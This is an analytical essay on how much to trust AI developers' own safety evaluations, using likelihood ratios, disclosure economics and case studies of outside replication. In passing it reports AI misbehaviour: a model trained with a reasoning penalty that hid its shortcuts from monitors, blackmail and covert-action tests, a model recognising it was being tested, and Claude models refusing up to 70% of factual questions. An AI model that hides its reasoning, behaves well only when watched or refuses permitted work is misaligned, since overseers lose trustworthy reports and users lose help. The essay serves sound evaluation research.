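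A slow review of a drug is still useful because the drug is the same substance ten years after its trial. An AI model, however, may have a successor within months. If a regulator took as long to review a model as the FDA takes to review a drug, few people might still be using the model by the time the regulator decided.

Medicine also has agreed endpoints, the outcomes that count as success or failure. Heart researchers who disagree about a treatment still all count deaths. AI developers have no endpoints as settled as these. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These were among the most detailed reports of the time, and all three covered some version of the same virology test.

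OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's test in which the model picks a single right answer. Both o3 and an older model, o1, scored 59%, which suggested no progress in a potentially dangerous skill. SecureBio later ran a harder version in which the model must pick every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. OpenAI's choice of format had hidden this improvement, though it didn't break any standard, because SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.

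Google's report gave no scores for human experts, so readers could see only that Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the rest.

The last difference is that many hospitals can run a trial of a drug once they have a supply of it, while outsiders can rarely repeat an AI developer's training runs. But medicine is less open than this suggests. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that only five of 409 trials with company funding had made their data available to others. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry funded alone and 80% of those it funded jointly.

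### Which remedies could carry over

A complete list of tests would be as useful in AI as in medicine, even if models change and people disagree about the right outcome to measure. A developer could give a regulator or auditor a record of every safety evaluation it ran on a model, including the abandoned ones. Its computers already log most of this information. Outsiders could then compare the published results with the full record, as Turner did for antidepressants. The American experience with trial results suggests that a legal duty to hand over the list would need enforced penalties.

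Reanalysis could even be easier for AI tests than in medicine. The raw data are mostly transcripts, which a regulator's staff could score again in days with a different method. They would need access to the transcripts and the skill to judge them, and rescoring could not fix a test that made too little effort to bring out a dangerous ability.

A monitoring board for AI would have to watch a model during training and internal use, before the company had committed to a release. Medical monitoring boards work because the people running a trial expect to follow a recommendation to stop. An AI board without that authority would be closer to an ordinary reviewer.

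Registration is less reliable for AI tests than for medical trials because it depends on researchers not already knowing the result. In medicine they usually do not, because nobody can secretly try out a trial on thousands of patients. But anyone can run an AI test in private for very little money, adjust the prompt and register the version that gave the answer they wanted.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) measured how much freedom this gives a researcher. Vaccaro ran 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the human habit of letting an irrelevant number pull an estimate towards it. The versions differed in such things as the model, the instructions and the treatment of outliers. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported that AI models share the human bias, lack it or have the opposite one. On Vaccaro's proposed registration form, researchers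 would give the exact model and the full wording of every prompt. They would also report how many prompts and models they had tried beforehand, but nobody can easily check that answer.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose a safeguard that relies on the rapid replacement of models. Researchers register a test, then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They cannot have tuned the test to that model because it did not exist when they registered the test.

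To test this, Thomas and colleagues chose tasks with known answers. One was to estimate how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which was presumably zero because public chatbots came later. They ran 11 versions of each task on 20 models and looked for versions that gave a false result. When they repeated those versions on the next model, the false result disappeared in 73.9% of cases for the peer reviews and 72.7% for a second task about food diaries. They had registered their own experiment in March 2026. Seven versions gave false results on the last model before that date, and six of those results disappeared on the first eligible model after it.

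This protocol protects against a researcher who fits the test to the model. But a developer can also fit its next model to the test, as Anthropic in effect did with two of the models that took its blackmail test. The protocol could support a developer's safety claim only if someone other than the developer kept the test questions secret, or if the model used to confirm the result came from another company.

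Thomas and colleagues were registering academic research, but advance registration of developers' own safety tests is still mostly a proposal. None of the three reports that Reed and colleagues examined stated concretely what result would have proved its conclusions wrong. Under McCaslin and colleagues' standard, developers would state this and say whether they registered it before testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a public plan even earlier, before anyone builds the test, so that developers cannot invent a rationale for the test after seeing the results. Neither proposal requires developers to publish dangerous details. McCaslin and colleagues suggest showing those to an independent body, which would vouch for them in the report.

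The pass mark is the most useful thing to register, because a developer can set one even when the field has no agreed endpoint. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) borrows the idea from medicine and warns that otherwise "the pass mark moves to wherever the result landed". It proposes that an independent supervisor define what counts as a finished review, check whether the developer has met its conditions and publish any exception. Until such a supervisor exists, developers would keep these records themselves and say so. The paper concedes that fixed rules would still require judgement about how to measure the result and whether it has met the pass mark.

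## How far should an interested expert's claim be discounted?

Until developers keep records like these, readers have to decide how much to believe a result from a company that wanted it. The company's interest is a reason to discount the result, but dismissing it entirely would discard evidence that may not exist anywhere else. Probability theory helps to decide how large the discount should be. A report is evidence for a safety method to the extent that the report is more likely if the method works than if it doesn't.

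The likelihood ratio measures how much a report that a safety method works should change a reader's belief. It is the chance of seeing the report if the method works, divided by the chance of seeing it if the method is useless. A ratio of 1 means the report is equally likely either way, so it should change nobody's mind. The reader multiplies their earlier odds that the method works by this ratio to get the updated odds.

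Suppose a reader starts at even odds, or 50%, that a method works. A disinterested tester, who gains nothing from either result, reports success for 90% of working methods and 10% of useless ones, so a reported success raises the odds to 9 to 1 (0.9 divided by 0.1). An interested tester reports success for 98% of working methods and 50% of useless ones, so a reported success raises the odds to only 1.96 to 1.

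| Report | Chance if the method works | Chance if it is useless | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disinterested tester: success | 90% | 10% | 9 | 90% |
| Interested tester: success | 98% | 50% | 1.96 | 66% |
| Disinterested tester: failure | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 10% |
| Interested tester: failure | 2% | 50% | 0.04 | 4% |

Suppose an interested tester evaluates 100 methods, half of which work. The tester passes 49 of the 50 working methods and 25 of the 50 useless ones. Of the 74 methods that pass, 49 work, or 66%. The 26 that fail include only one working method.

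These rates are invented, but a tester can pass half of all useless methods without lying. In the earlier example, reporting only the best of eight tests was enough. The discount should therefore depend more on how much freedom the tester had than on how much money was at stake. A developer that fixed its pass mark in advance and published every run would deserve a ratio close to the disinterested tester's.

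Nobody has measured how often AI developers endorse safety methods that work and how often they endorse ones that don't. Even in medicine, research on the sponsorship effect shows only how much more often sponsored studies favour a product than other studies do. To decide how far to discount a sponsored study, a reader would also need to know how often such studies favour a product that doesn't work.

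Discounting an interested expert's claim moves its likelihood ratio towards 1 but should not normally push it below 1. People who dismiss a company's good result with "they would say that" are in effect claiming that the ratio is exactly 1, meaning that the company would have been just as likely to announce success if the method had failed. That may be true of a slogan, but it is rarely true of a detailed result that could have come out differently.

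The reader's initial estimate also matters. A reader who gave the method only a 10% chance beforehand should raise that to 18% after the interested tester's success, or to 50% after the disinterested tester's.

### When a second tester helps

If a disinterested tester then repeats the work separately and also reports success, the reader multiplies the odds by 9 again. Belief rises from 66% to about 95%, which is more than the disinterested result alone would have justified.

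This calculation assumes that the second tester doesn't share the first one's faults. Suppose instead that both use the same flawed questions, and a useless method that passed the first test passes the second 60% of the time. If a working method still passes 90% of the time, it is only 1.5 times as likely as a useless one to pass the second test, and a second success raises belief that the method works to about 75%.

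In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman considers the extreme case of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Their agreement adds no evidence that the guru is right, because they would agree just as readily if the guru were wrong. A second expert who agrees with the first only 80% or 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the first is right or wrong. The second expert's opinion does add weight if they ran a separate experiment, or if they examined the first expert's reasons and would have objected to bad ones.

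Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's formal argument depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the principle is not true in general. One reason to take the objection seriously is that people can choose whom to follow. If an engineer compares several safety methods and adopts a rival company's, that choice is some evidence for the method, even if the engineer hasn't repeated the rival's tests. But if ten colleagues endorse a method after reading the same internal results, their endorsements together provide little more evidence than one would.

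Rival companies can usefully test each other's models. In summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internally developed safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, according to OpenAI (2025). Neither company had a commercial reason to flatter the other. But both benefit when the public trusts AI companies, and each knew the other would publish results about its models, which may have encouraged politeness.

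### Admissions against interest

An interested tester's report of failure is the strongest evidence in the table. It counts 25 to 1 against the method, compared with 9 to 1 for the same report from a disinterested tester, because someone who wants a success almost never reports that a working method failed. Admissions against interest get extra weight for the same reason, since people are less likely to make a statement that harms them if it is false.

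Google made an admission of this kind in October 2026. Developers often look for signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to this reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer of them.

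Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the course of training, while words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to mention fewer of its shortcuts.

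The admission went against Google's interests in part, because it revealed a training mistake and showed that a common way of monitoring models can stop working by accident. But Google also had reasons to publish. It presented the mistake as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, so the result supported its existing policy.

Competition with OpenAI may have been another reason. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a TechCrunch report from September that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique for working outside the usual sequential reasoning. Evidence that readable reasoning is fragile and worth protecting would have helped a competitor then. This is only an inference from the timing, and nothing shows that Google had OpenAI in mind.

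An admission can be much weaker evidence when the expert has other motives for making it. If the interested tester in the example had another reason to report failure, and so reported it for 20% of working methods instead of 2%, a reported failure would lower belief that a method works only to 29%, not 4%. Google's other motives, though, better explain why it published the result than how the result could be wrong. Inventing an embarrassing accident would be an odd way to defend a policy, and the comparison run supports the finding, so it deserves a good deal of trust.

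The same passage describes the run as small and "not part of any production model". This description protects Google's products, so readers should discount it like any other reassurance. Cheng notes that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is better than any current model at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant test did not exist. This is a reason to want more detail, though it does not show that Google trained that model with a similar penalty.

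An admission also shouldn't raise trust in every other claim published with it. In the same announcement, Google reported that Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behavior. That may well be true, but a company can gain from admitting a small fault if doing so makes readers more willing to accept a large reassurance.

### What to infer from silence

Companies often say nothing about a risk or a test, and economists have an argument for treating this silence as bad news. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller of boxes that each hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside, can print the number for free and cannot lie, because buyers can count the apples afterwards. If the seller promises "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a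 seller with seven would have promised seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by stating the true number.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reached the same result for "games of persuasion", in which an interested party chooses which data to show a decision-maker. In one example, a firm is dealing with its regulator. If the regulator assumes the worst about anything missing, the firm's best strategy is to disclose everything.

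The argument depends on the strong assumptions that disclosure costs nothing and that the buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back. In effect, the buyer can verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know", which Milgrom calls an extreme assumption. Outsiders can't verify this for an AI developer. If a system card has no result for some danger, they can't tell whether the company hid a test result or never ran a test.

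The argument also weakens when a company has a legitimate reason to withhold results. Suppose a developer hides every bad result, and trade secrets or the risk of misuse also stop it from publishing 30% of its good ones. It then publishes nothing 30% of the time when a method works and every time when it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 0.3, so a reader who gave the method a 50% chance of working should lower that to 23% if no result appears. If legitimate reasons block 80% of good results, the reader should lower it only to 44%. A company that wants to hide bad results therefore benefits from having many legitimate reasons for secrecy. Its silence is easier to interpret if it says what it withheld and why, whether it left out a whole test or only redacted a paragraph.

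Fortune (2025) reported in April that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card (another name for a system card), although it had promised at a summit in Seoul the year before to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson told Fortune that the model had been tested before release. The promise made the missing card more informative, because Google could not easily say that it doesn't publish such things. A buyer in Grossman's market would have taken the missing card to mean the worst possible model, but part of the explanation turned out to be delay. Google later published a card, which critics called meagre.

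OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. Fortune quotes the company's explanation that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's reasoning models beat it on many benchmarks. If that was the real reason, the missing report was weak evidence about the model's safety, because OpenAI would have left it out whatever the tests showed. But OpenAI itself decided which models counted as frontier, and it was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o.

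Even complete honesty doesn't help much if readers have too little time to review all the evidence. Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the seller's data. The seller shows the most favourable items, so a sensible buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A reader with time for only ten results from a long system card should make the same assumption if the developer chose the ten.

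### Claims that nobody can check

Grossman distinguishes a claim about a diamond's weight, which anyone can check after the sale, from a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world. A model's reported score on a published test is like the claim about the diamond. A developer's statement that the remaining risk is "low" is more like the doctor's claim, because no outside body defines "low".

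*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when a speaker knows more than the listener and wants something slightly different, the speaker can credibly communicate only which rough category the truth falls into. Under further assumptions, communication becomes more informative as the two sides' preferences become more similar.

A simple version of their model shows why. Suppose an AI model's safety is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. Readers want to act on the true value, while the company wants them to act as if it were 0.1 higher. If the company could name any number, it would add 0.1 to the true value. Readers would learn to subtract 0.1, and the company would then add more.

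The most informative language that remains credible has two words, one for values below 0.3 and one for values above. Readers treat a model in the lower group as 0.15 and a model in the upper group as 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. A company whose model is exactly at 0.3 wants readers to act on 0.4, halfway between those averages, so it is indifferent between the two words. Companies below 0.3 prefer the lower word and companies above it prefer the upper one. If the gap between what the company and its readers want is 0.25 or more, readers can learn nothing from the company's choice of word.

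In this example the reassuring word covers 70% of the range, including some fairly unsafe models, while the alarming word is more precise. Readers may therefore learn less than they expect from fine distinctions between unverifiable labels, such as "low" and "very low". However, the example leaves out lawsuits and reputation, which both give developers a reason to be more exact.

A company can also back up a claim with money. Grossman shows that buyers who can't verify quality but can see a breakdown should distrust a seller who offers less than a full warranty. A developer could similarly accept liability if a safeguard fails in a defined way. This would work better for frequent, modest failures than for a disaster too large for the company to pay for.

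### Choosing between experts

The reader often has to choose between a company expert and a critic who disagree. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, other people's assessments of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

A layperson usually can't judge the technical parts of an argument but can see whether each side answers the other's objections. Goldman suggests that if one expert does so consistently and the other doesn't, the first probably knows more. He warns that quick, polished answers may only reflect coaching, a concern that applies to companies with large press offices. In AI, a critic may also leave a claim unanswered because the company has the data needed to answer it. A more revealing test is whether the developer answers objections that only it could answer,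 as Kutasov and colleagues did when they tested their blackmail training on separate audits.

Agreement among many experts strengthens a claim only if the experts are at least partly independent. Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because established experts award them to people who have mastered the field's accepted methods. A researcher's credentials are therefore good evidence that the researcher can run a test, but little evidence of whether an employer allowed them to publish an unfavorable result.

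Goldman advises trusting the unbiased expert when two experts disagree, only one is clearly biased, and there is nothing else to go on. But he points out that a whole field can share a bias, since researchers who compete for funding may exaggerate the strength of their evidence to outsiders. Critics of AI companies may also have grants or reputations that depend on AI being dangerous. The philosopher Alexander Guerrero asks what a layperson should do when every available expert may have a bias, and suggests that this is the usual situation. One partial answer is to look for points on which people with opposite interests agree, because no single bias explains their agreement. For example, a developer and its harshest critic might both report that a safeguard failed.

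Experts with no financial interest can also be unreliable. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* cites evidence that experts are prone to much the same cognitive biases as novices, so the figures of 90% and 10% for the disinterested tester are generous.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because a claim that only an expert can judge today may become easy for anyone to check later. Few people in 2001 could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but everyone there on the day will know. A developer's safety claims can become checkable too. If a company says a filter will resist attack, for example, outsiders can measure how long it lasts.

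Judging experts by their past predictions works badly for rare disasters. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% per release and another puts it at 5%. A release without a catastrophe favours the first expert by a ratio of only 1.04 to one (0.99 divided by 0.95). Even 20 such releases in a row would favour the first by only a little over two to one. A developer's record on small, frequent predictions is therefore more useful than the fact that none of its models has yet caused a catastrophe.

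*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether this approach reliably leads laypeople from doubt to a better justified judgement. Goldman himself calls the layperson's situation "often daunting". This concern is reasonable for AI safety, since most readers lack good evidence about the track records of the people involved and may have to settle for being less certain than either expert.

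### Is it a fallacy to judge a claim by its source?

People who work for developers may object that discounting their claims because of their interests is ad hominem, since it attacks the speaker instead of the claim. They are right about arguments that the reader can inspect. A proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it, and a critic who has found no error can't refute it by mentioning that the author owns shares in the developer.

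A report that a model passed a test is mostly testimony, which readers accept because they trust the person who saw the result. Battersby treats an appeal to a credible source as reasonable support that falls short of proof, and proposes questions for testing it, such as whether other experts agree and whether the claim has been peer reviewed. A witness's interest, like a witness's eyesight, affects how much weight the testimony deserves but doesn't show that it is false. It would therefore be a fallacy to conclude that a method doesn't work because the company claiming it works also sells it.

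A developer's interest should matter less the more it lets others check its claims. If it releases the model and the full test, readers can run the test themselves instead of relying on its word. Publishing selected transcripts helps less, because the developer still chooses which ones readers see.

A reader can also discount too much. One who ignored the interested tester completely would avoid being fooled by 25 useless methods out of 100, but would also pass up 49 that work and not learn which 25 useless ones the tester had correctly rejected. If everybody did this, developers would have little reason to produce good evidence. Milgrom describes such an outcome, in which the buyer ignores every report and the seller supplies only uninformative ones. He considers it unnatural, because a sensible buyer would not ignore precise information. But a public that had decided never to believe AI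 companies might produce something close to it.

How confident one needs to be that a safety method works depends on the decision. A 66% chance may be ample reason to add the method to a model that a company will release anyway, if the method is cheap and harmless. If the method is the only thing that makes a dangerous model safe to release, even 95% confidence leaves a one in twenty chance that it does not work.

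## Which safety methods can outsiders replicate, and what have they found?

Outsiders can raise or lower confidence in a developer's safety findings through replication, which means repeating a study with new data, models or people to see whether the result holds. They might rerun the developer's code, test the product it sells, or try its method on an open model, whose weights (the numbers it learned in training) anyone can download.

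| What the outsider does | What the work needs | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns the original experiment | The developer's code, data and model | Whether the reported number is right | Whether the test was a good one |
| Repeats the method on an open model | A full description of the method, training data, open weights, computing power | Whether the method works in other hands | Whether it works on the developer's larger model |
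| Tests the released product | An account and money for queries | How the product behaves now | Which part of the training made it behave that way |

Rerunning the original experiment is the most direct check, but outsiders can rarely do this with a commercial model unless the company helps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers, says evaluators may need a near-identical version of the model and a complete record of the procedure, including the exact prompts and scoring rubrics. The Forum's members are the companies that outsiders would be checking, so they have some interest in stressing the difficulty. But the Forum also says that replication tends to uncover problems, such as coding errors in the original test and scores that change with small differences in wording.

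Testing a product is much easier, but the company can change the model behind its interface at any time. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) therefore used only open models, whose weights stay the same after the study ends.

Academic rules do little to make up for missing access. The NeurIPS conference, where much AI research appears, has a checklist for authors, which *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2026) reprints. For closed models, the conference asks that other researchers have "some path to reproducing or verifying the results". A company can meet this standard by letting researchers query the model, even if nobody outside the company could repeat its safety training.

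### Constitutional training

In December 2022 Anthropic introduced constitutional AI, a way of training a model to be harmless with few human labels. The developer writes a list of principles. The model answers harmful requests, criticises each answer against one of the principles and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the revised answers. In a second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, an AI picks the one that fits the principles better, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the chosen one more often. Anthropic used a model with about 52 billion parameters, or learned numbers. According to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), the method makes models substantially more harmless but less helpful.

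*Constitution or Collapse?* (Zhang, 2025) repeated both stages on Llama 3-8B, an open Meta model less than a sixth of that size. Harmful requests succeeded 71% of the time against a version with ordinary instruction training, and 42% of the time after constitutional training. The model's average score on a conversation test fell from 6.05 to 5.46. Most of this loss came in the second turn of each conversation, where the score dropped from 5.28 to 4.28. Like Anthropic, Zhang found that constitutional training made the model safer but less useful.

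Zhang also found that the final model sometimes got stuck at the end of an answer, wishing the user a great day over and over, a problem Anthropic had not reported. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the rewritten answers, which the model had learned to imitate, and suggested that only larger models can improve themselves in this way. But Zhang tried only one size of model and did not repeat the training with the emojis removed, so the experiment can't establish that a larger model is needed, and the fault may have been in the data.

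Zhang works at Stanford, but the replication relied heavily on the principles, prompts and set of harmful questions that Anthropic had published. Using the same materials makes the comparison fairer, though any flaw in them would affect both studies. Zhang also changed Anthropic's method by using a simpler training algorithm and having OpenAI's GPT-4o pick the better answers in the second stage, so the small model's training relied partly on a much stronger model.

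Chacón Menke and Phan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the step in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, with no training afterwards. They used four open models with between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and first suppressed the models' tendency to refuse so that any improvement would come from the self-criticism. On 90 harmful prompts, the two models built on Llama improved a great deal. Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5 improved little, and some of their critiques suggested ways to improve the harmful content.

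All four models were about the same size, so size alone can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that suppressing the models' refusals beforehand damaged some more than others. On a test of everyday moral judgement, where guessing would score about 50%, it lowered Qwen2.5's score from 73.7% to 53.7% but barely changed Llama's. Qwen2.5 may have failed at self-criticism because the researchers had impaired its moral judgement, rather than because of a flaw in Anthropic's method.

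Together, these studies are decent evidence that self-criticism can make a model less harmful without Anthropic's involvement. They are much weaker evidence about Claude, because Anthropic's training has changed since 2022 and nobody outside the company can repeat it.

### Sparse autoencoders

A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, and a single number usually contributes to many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that converts this list into a much longer one in which only a few entries are nonzero at a time. Researchers hope each entry, called a feature, will correspond to one recognisable concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They could then look for features linked to deception or harmful intent, or steer the model by turning a feature up or down.

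In 2024 Anthropic reported extracting such features from Claude 3 Sonnet and using them to influence what the model wrote. Outsiders could not repeat this on Claude, but Google released Gemma Scope, a collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models. Independent researchers soon tested these autoencoders.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared Google's autoencoders with simpler tools on 500 concepts. It tested how well each tool could detect a concept in a text, and how well it could steer a model to write about that concept without losing fluency or ignoring the user's instruction. The table gives averages over two Gemma models. Steering scores run from 0 to 2, and a detection score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

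| Method | Steering | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, an inexpensive form of extra training | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a new method from Wu and colleagues | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

Difference in means is about as simple as such a tool can be. Researchers average the model's internal numbers separately over texts that contain the concept and texts that don't, then subtract one average from the other. This method beat the autoencoders on both tasks.

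Wu and colleagues also had an interest in the result, since they wrote the test and entered a new method in it. They acknowledged that Google's features performed poorly partly because an automated process had labelled them, often badly. When they used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept, the detection score rose to 0.917, but steering did not improve.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, followed up on the labelling problem. They first steered with 100 random features under the old labels and largely reproduced the *AxBench* scores. Then they relabelled features by checking which ones were active on posts that Stack Exchange users had tagged with a given topic, and set the steering strength separately for each feature. With these changes, the autoencoders performed nearly as well as LoRA but still worse than simply asking the model.

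But Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the features that best matched a tag, whereas Wu and colleagues had sampled concepts from the whole list. The newer result therefore shows that good features exist and can steer a model. A safety team also has to find a good feature for the particular danger it is worried about.

The work also needed little computing power. Jørgensen and Hansen could run most of their experiments within 24 hours on a single machine with data-centre chips, and some on a gaming graphics card. The two researchers, at a Danish university, could challenge a Stanford result because Google had released the model and the autoencoders, and Stanford had released the test.

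Google DeepMind's own researchers were disappointed too. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, whose team had built Gemma Scope, tried to use it to detect harmful intent in users' requests. They compared it with a linear probe, a simple classifier they trained directly on the model's internal numbers. The probe was nearly perfect, even on types of request absent from its training data. A detector using one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training examples. One using about 20 features could, but it did worse on the new types of request. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed about half the gap.

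The team gave this research a lower priority and said that the field had probably invested too much in it. This admission deserves extra weight because it devalued years of the researchers' own work. They did report one success, which was using the autoencoders to find that only the harmless examples in the data contained questions, so a detector could have scored well just by checking for question marks.

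Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not beat a linear probe on this task, so the failure showed little about autoencoders in particular. Smith and colleagues partly agreed, writing that they had become more confused about whether the best possible autoencoder should outperform a probe. They also noted that Anthropic's researchers had found a slight advantage for autoencoders in detecting misuse of biology. The two companies used different tasks, so both results may be right. Anthropic has invested heavily in autoencoders, but Marks also volunteered that a plain text search had done well in one of the company's own showcases for them.

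Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) reached a similar verdict to Google's in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, but the two verdicts are not fully independent. Two of the paper's five authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also co-wrote the Google DeepMind post. Wu and colleagues thanked Nanda for advice and used Google's autoencoders, so a flaw in those autoencoders could have affected several of the negative results.

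Two other facts make the negative verdict more credible. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, by the Kantamneni team, says they "really wanted SAEs to win" but that promising early results kept disappearing once they built a strong alternative for comparison. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which shares no authors with the other papers, took a different approach and tested autoencoders on artificial data with known features. The autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features. On three further measures, partly random autoencoders scored 0.87, 0.69 and 0.73, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for fully trained ones.

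Outsiders mostly added a comparison with something simpler, which was enough to change the practical conclusion. They did not show that Anthropic's or Google's original observations were false.

### Training against covert misbehaviour

OpenAI has trained models not to act covertly, for example by hiding from users things they would object to. In 2025 it stress-tested this training with Apollo Research, an outside evaluator that specialises in deceptive behaviour. Apollo brought expertise and a reputation separate from OpenAI's. But OpenAI supplied the models and the two organisations published together, so the study was a collaboration rather than an independent replication.

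To replicate the effect of the special training, an outsider would need a copy of the model from before that training and the means to train it in the same way. Testing only the released model is not enough, because a low rate of covert action could result from the special training, from any other part of the model's development, or from the model having become better at avoiding detection.

Apollo Research has more access than most outsiders. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which covered strategic deception and sabotage and compared the model with pre-release checkpoints (versions saved during development). This comparison can show when a behaviour changed. But developers usually change several things between checkpoints, so showing that a particular method caused the change requires a version that differs only in that method.

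Researchers could try similar training on an open model, but the model might not misbehave covertly often enough to study. They would then have to teach it to. Behaviour that a researcher has just added may be easier to remove than behaviour that emerged over months of commercial training, so a success would be hard to interpret.

### When a rival does the testing

Other developers have the skill and computing power to check a competitor's work. In a summer 2025 exchange, OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which ran ChatGPT at the time. Each company relaxed some of its models' safeguards so that the other could run its own tests. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public interface, so another evaluator with the same permission could have done OpenAI's half of the work.

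Some of the results depended on who had written the test. OpenAI replayed to Claude a set of conversations that its staff had developed by looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's own models. OpenAI therefore expected Claude to do very well, and it did. In another test, Claude matched o3 only after OpenAI corrected for its automatic grader's mistakes. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions and said it was not aiming for exact comparisons.

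In a test of factual accuracy, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini declined less often but made up more facts. Which record a developer prefers will depend on whether it worries more about false answers or unhelpful ones.

Anthropic found faults in OpenAI's models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that o3 was the most robust of them, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more readily with misuse. OpenAI replied that the findings broadly matched its existing research priorities and that GPT-5, launched earlier that month, was significantly better. The exercise did not cover GPT-5, so the improvement may be real, but the claim was again OpenAI's own.

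A competitor has little reason to look for faults that both companies share, because publishing them would damage its own product too. The Anthropic team did admit one shared weakness. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI* quotes the team describing the science of these evaluations as "new and far from mature". Both companies tested only finished models, and neither repeated the other's training, so the exercise could not confirm that any particular safety method worked.

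Independent researchers also test safeguards against misuse, and they have found some published defences weaker than first reported.

### Why size matters

Outsiders mostly replicate safety methods on small models because they can't afford to train large ones. A failure on a small model may be weak evidence against the method. Constitutional training, for instance, requires a model to detect flaws in its own answers, and a small model may not be capable enough to do so.

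A failed replication can also be the replicator's fault. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) introduces Faraday, an AI agent that repeats published research. Faraday reproduced claims from a number of papers but failed on several others whose results its creators had good reason to trust. They do not treat any of its failures as evidence of a fundamental problem in the original work. Agents like this may soon make replication much cheaper, but readers will need to know how often they fail on sound results.

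Success on a small model can also be misleading. A larger model may be able to misbehave in ways the small one never did, or it may recognise that it is being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A method that removes crude misbehaviour from a small model might teach a large one to behave well only during tests.

Even a modest difference in model size can change how methods compare. In *AxBench*, the new method from Wu and colleagues was competitive with prompting on a model with 2 billion parameters. On a model with 9 billion, prompting's score rose from about 0.7 to nearly 1.1, while the new method did not improve and fell far behind. The sparse autoencoders scored about the same on both models. Commercial models are probably many times larger, so there is little reason to expect these rankings to hold for them.

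Replicating a safety method on a small model should usually change a reader's opinion only modestly, whether the replication succeeds or fails. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a method that works on the large model also works on a small one half the time, and that a method that is useless on the large model works on the small one 30% of the time. The reader who was 66% confident after the interested tester's report should then become about 76% confident if a small replication succeeds and 58% confident if it fails. If a disinterested tester had repeated the work on the large model, the reader would have moved to 95% or 18%.

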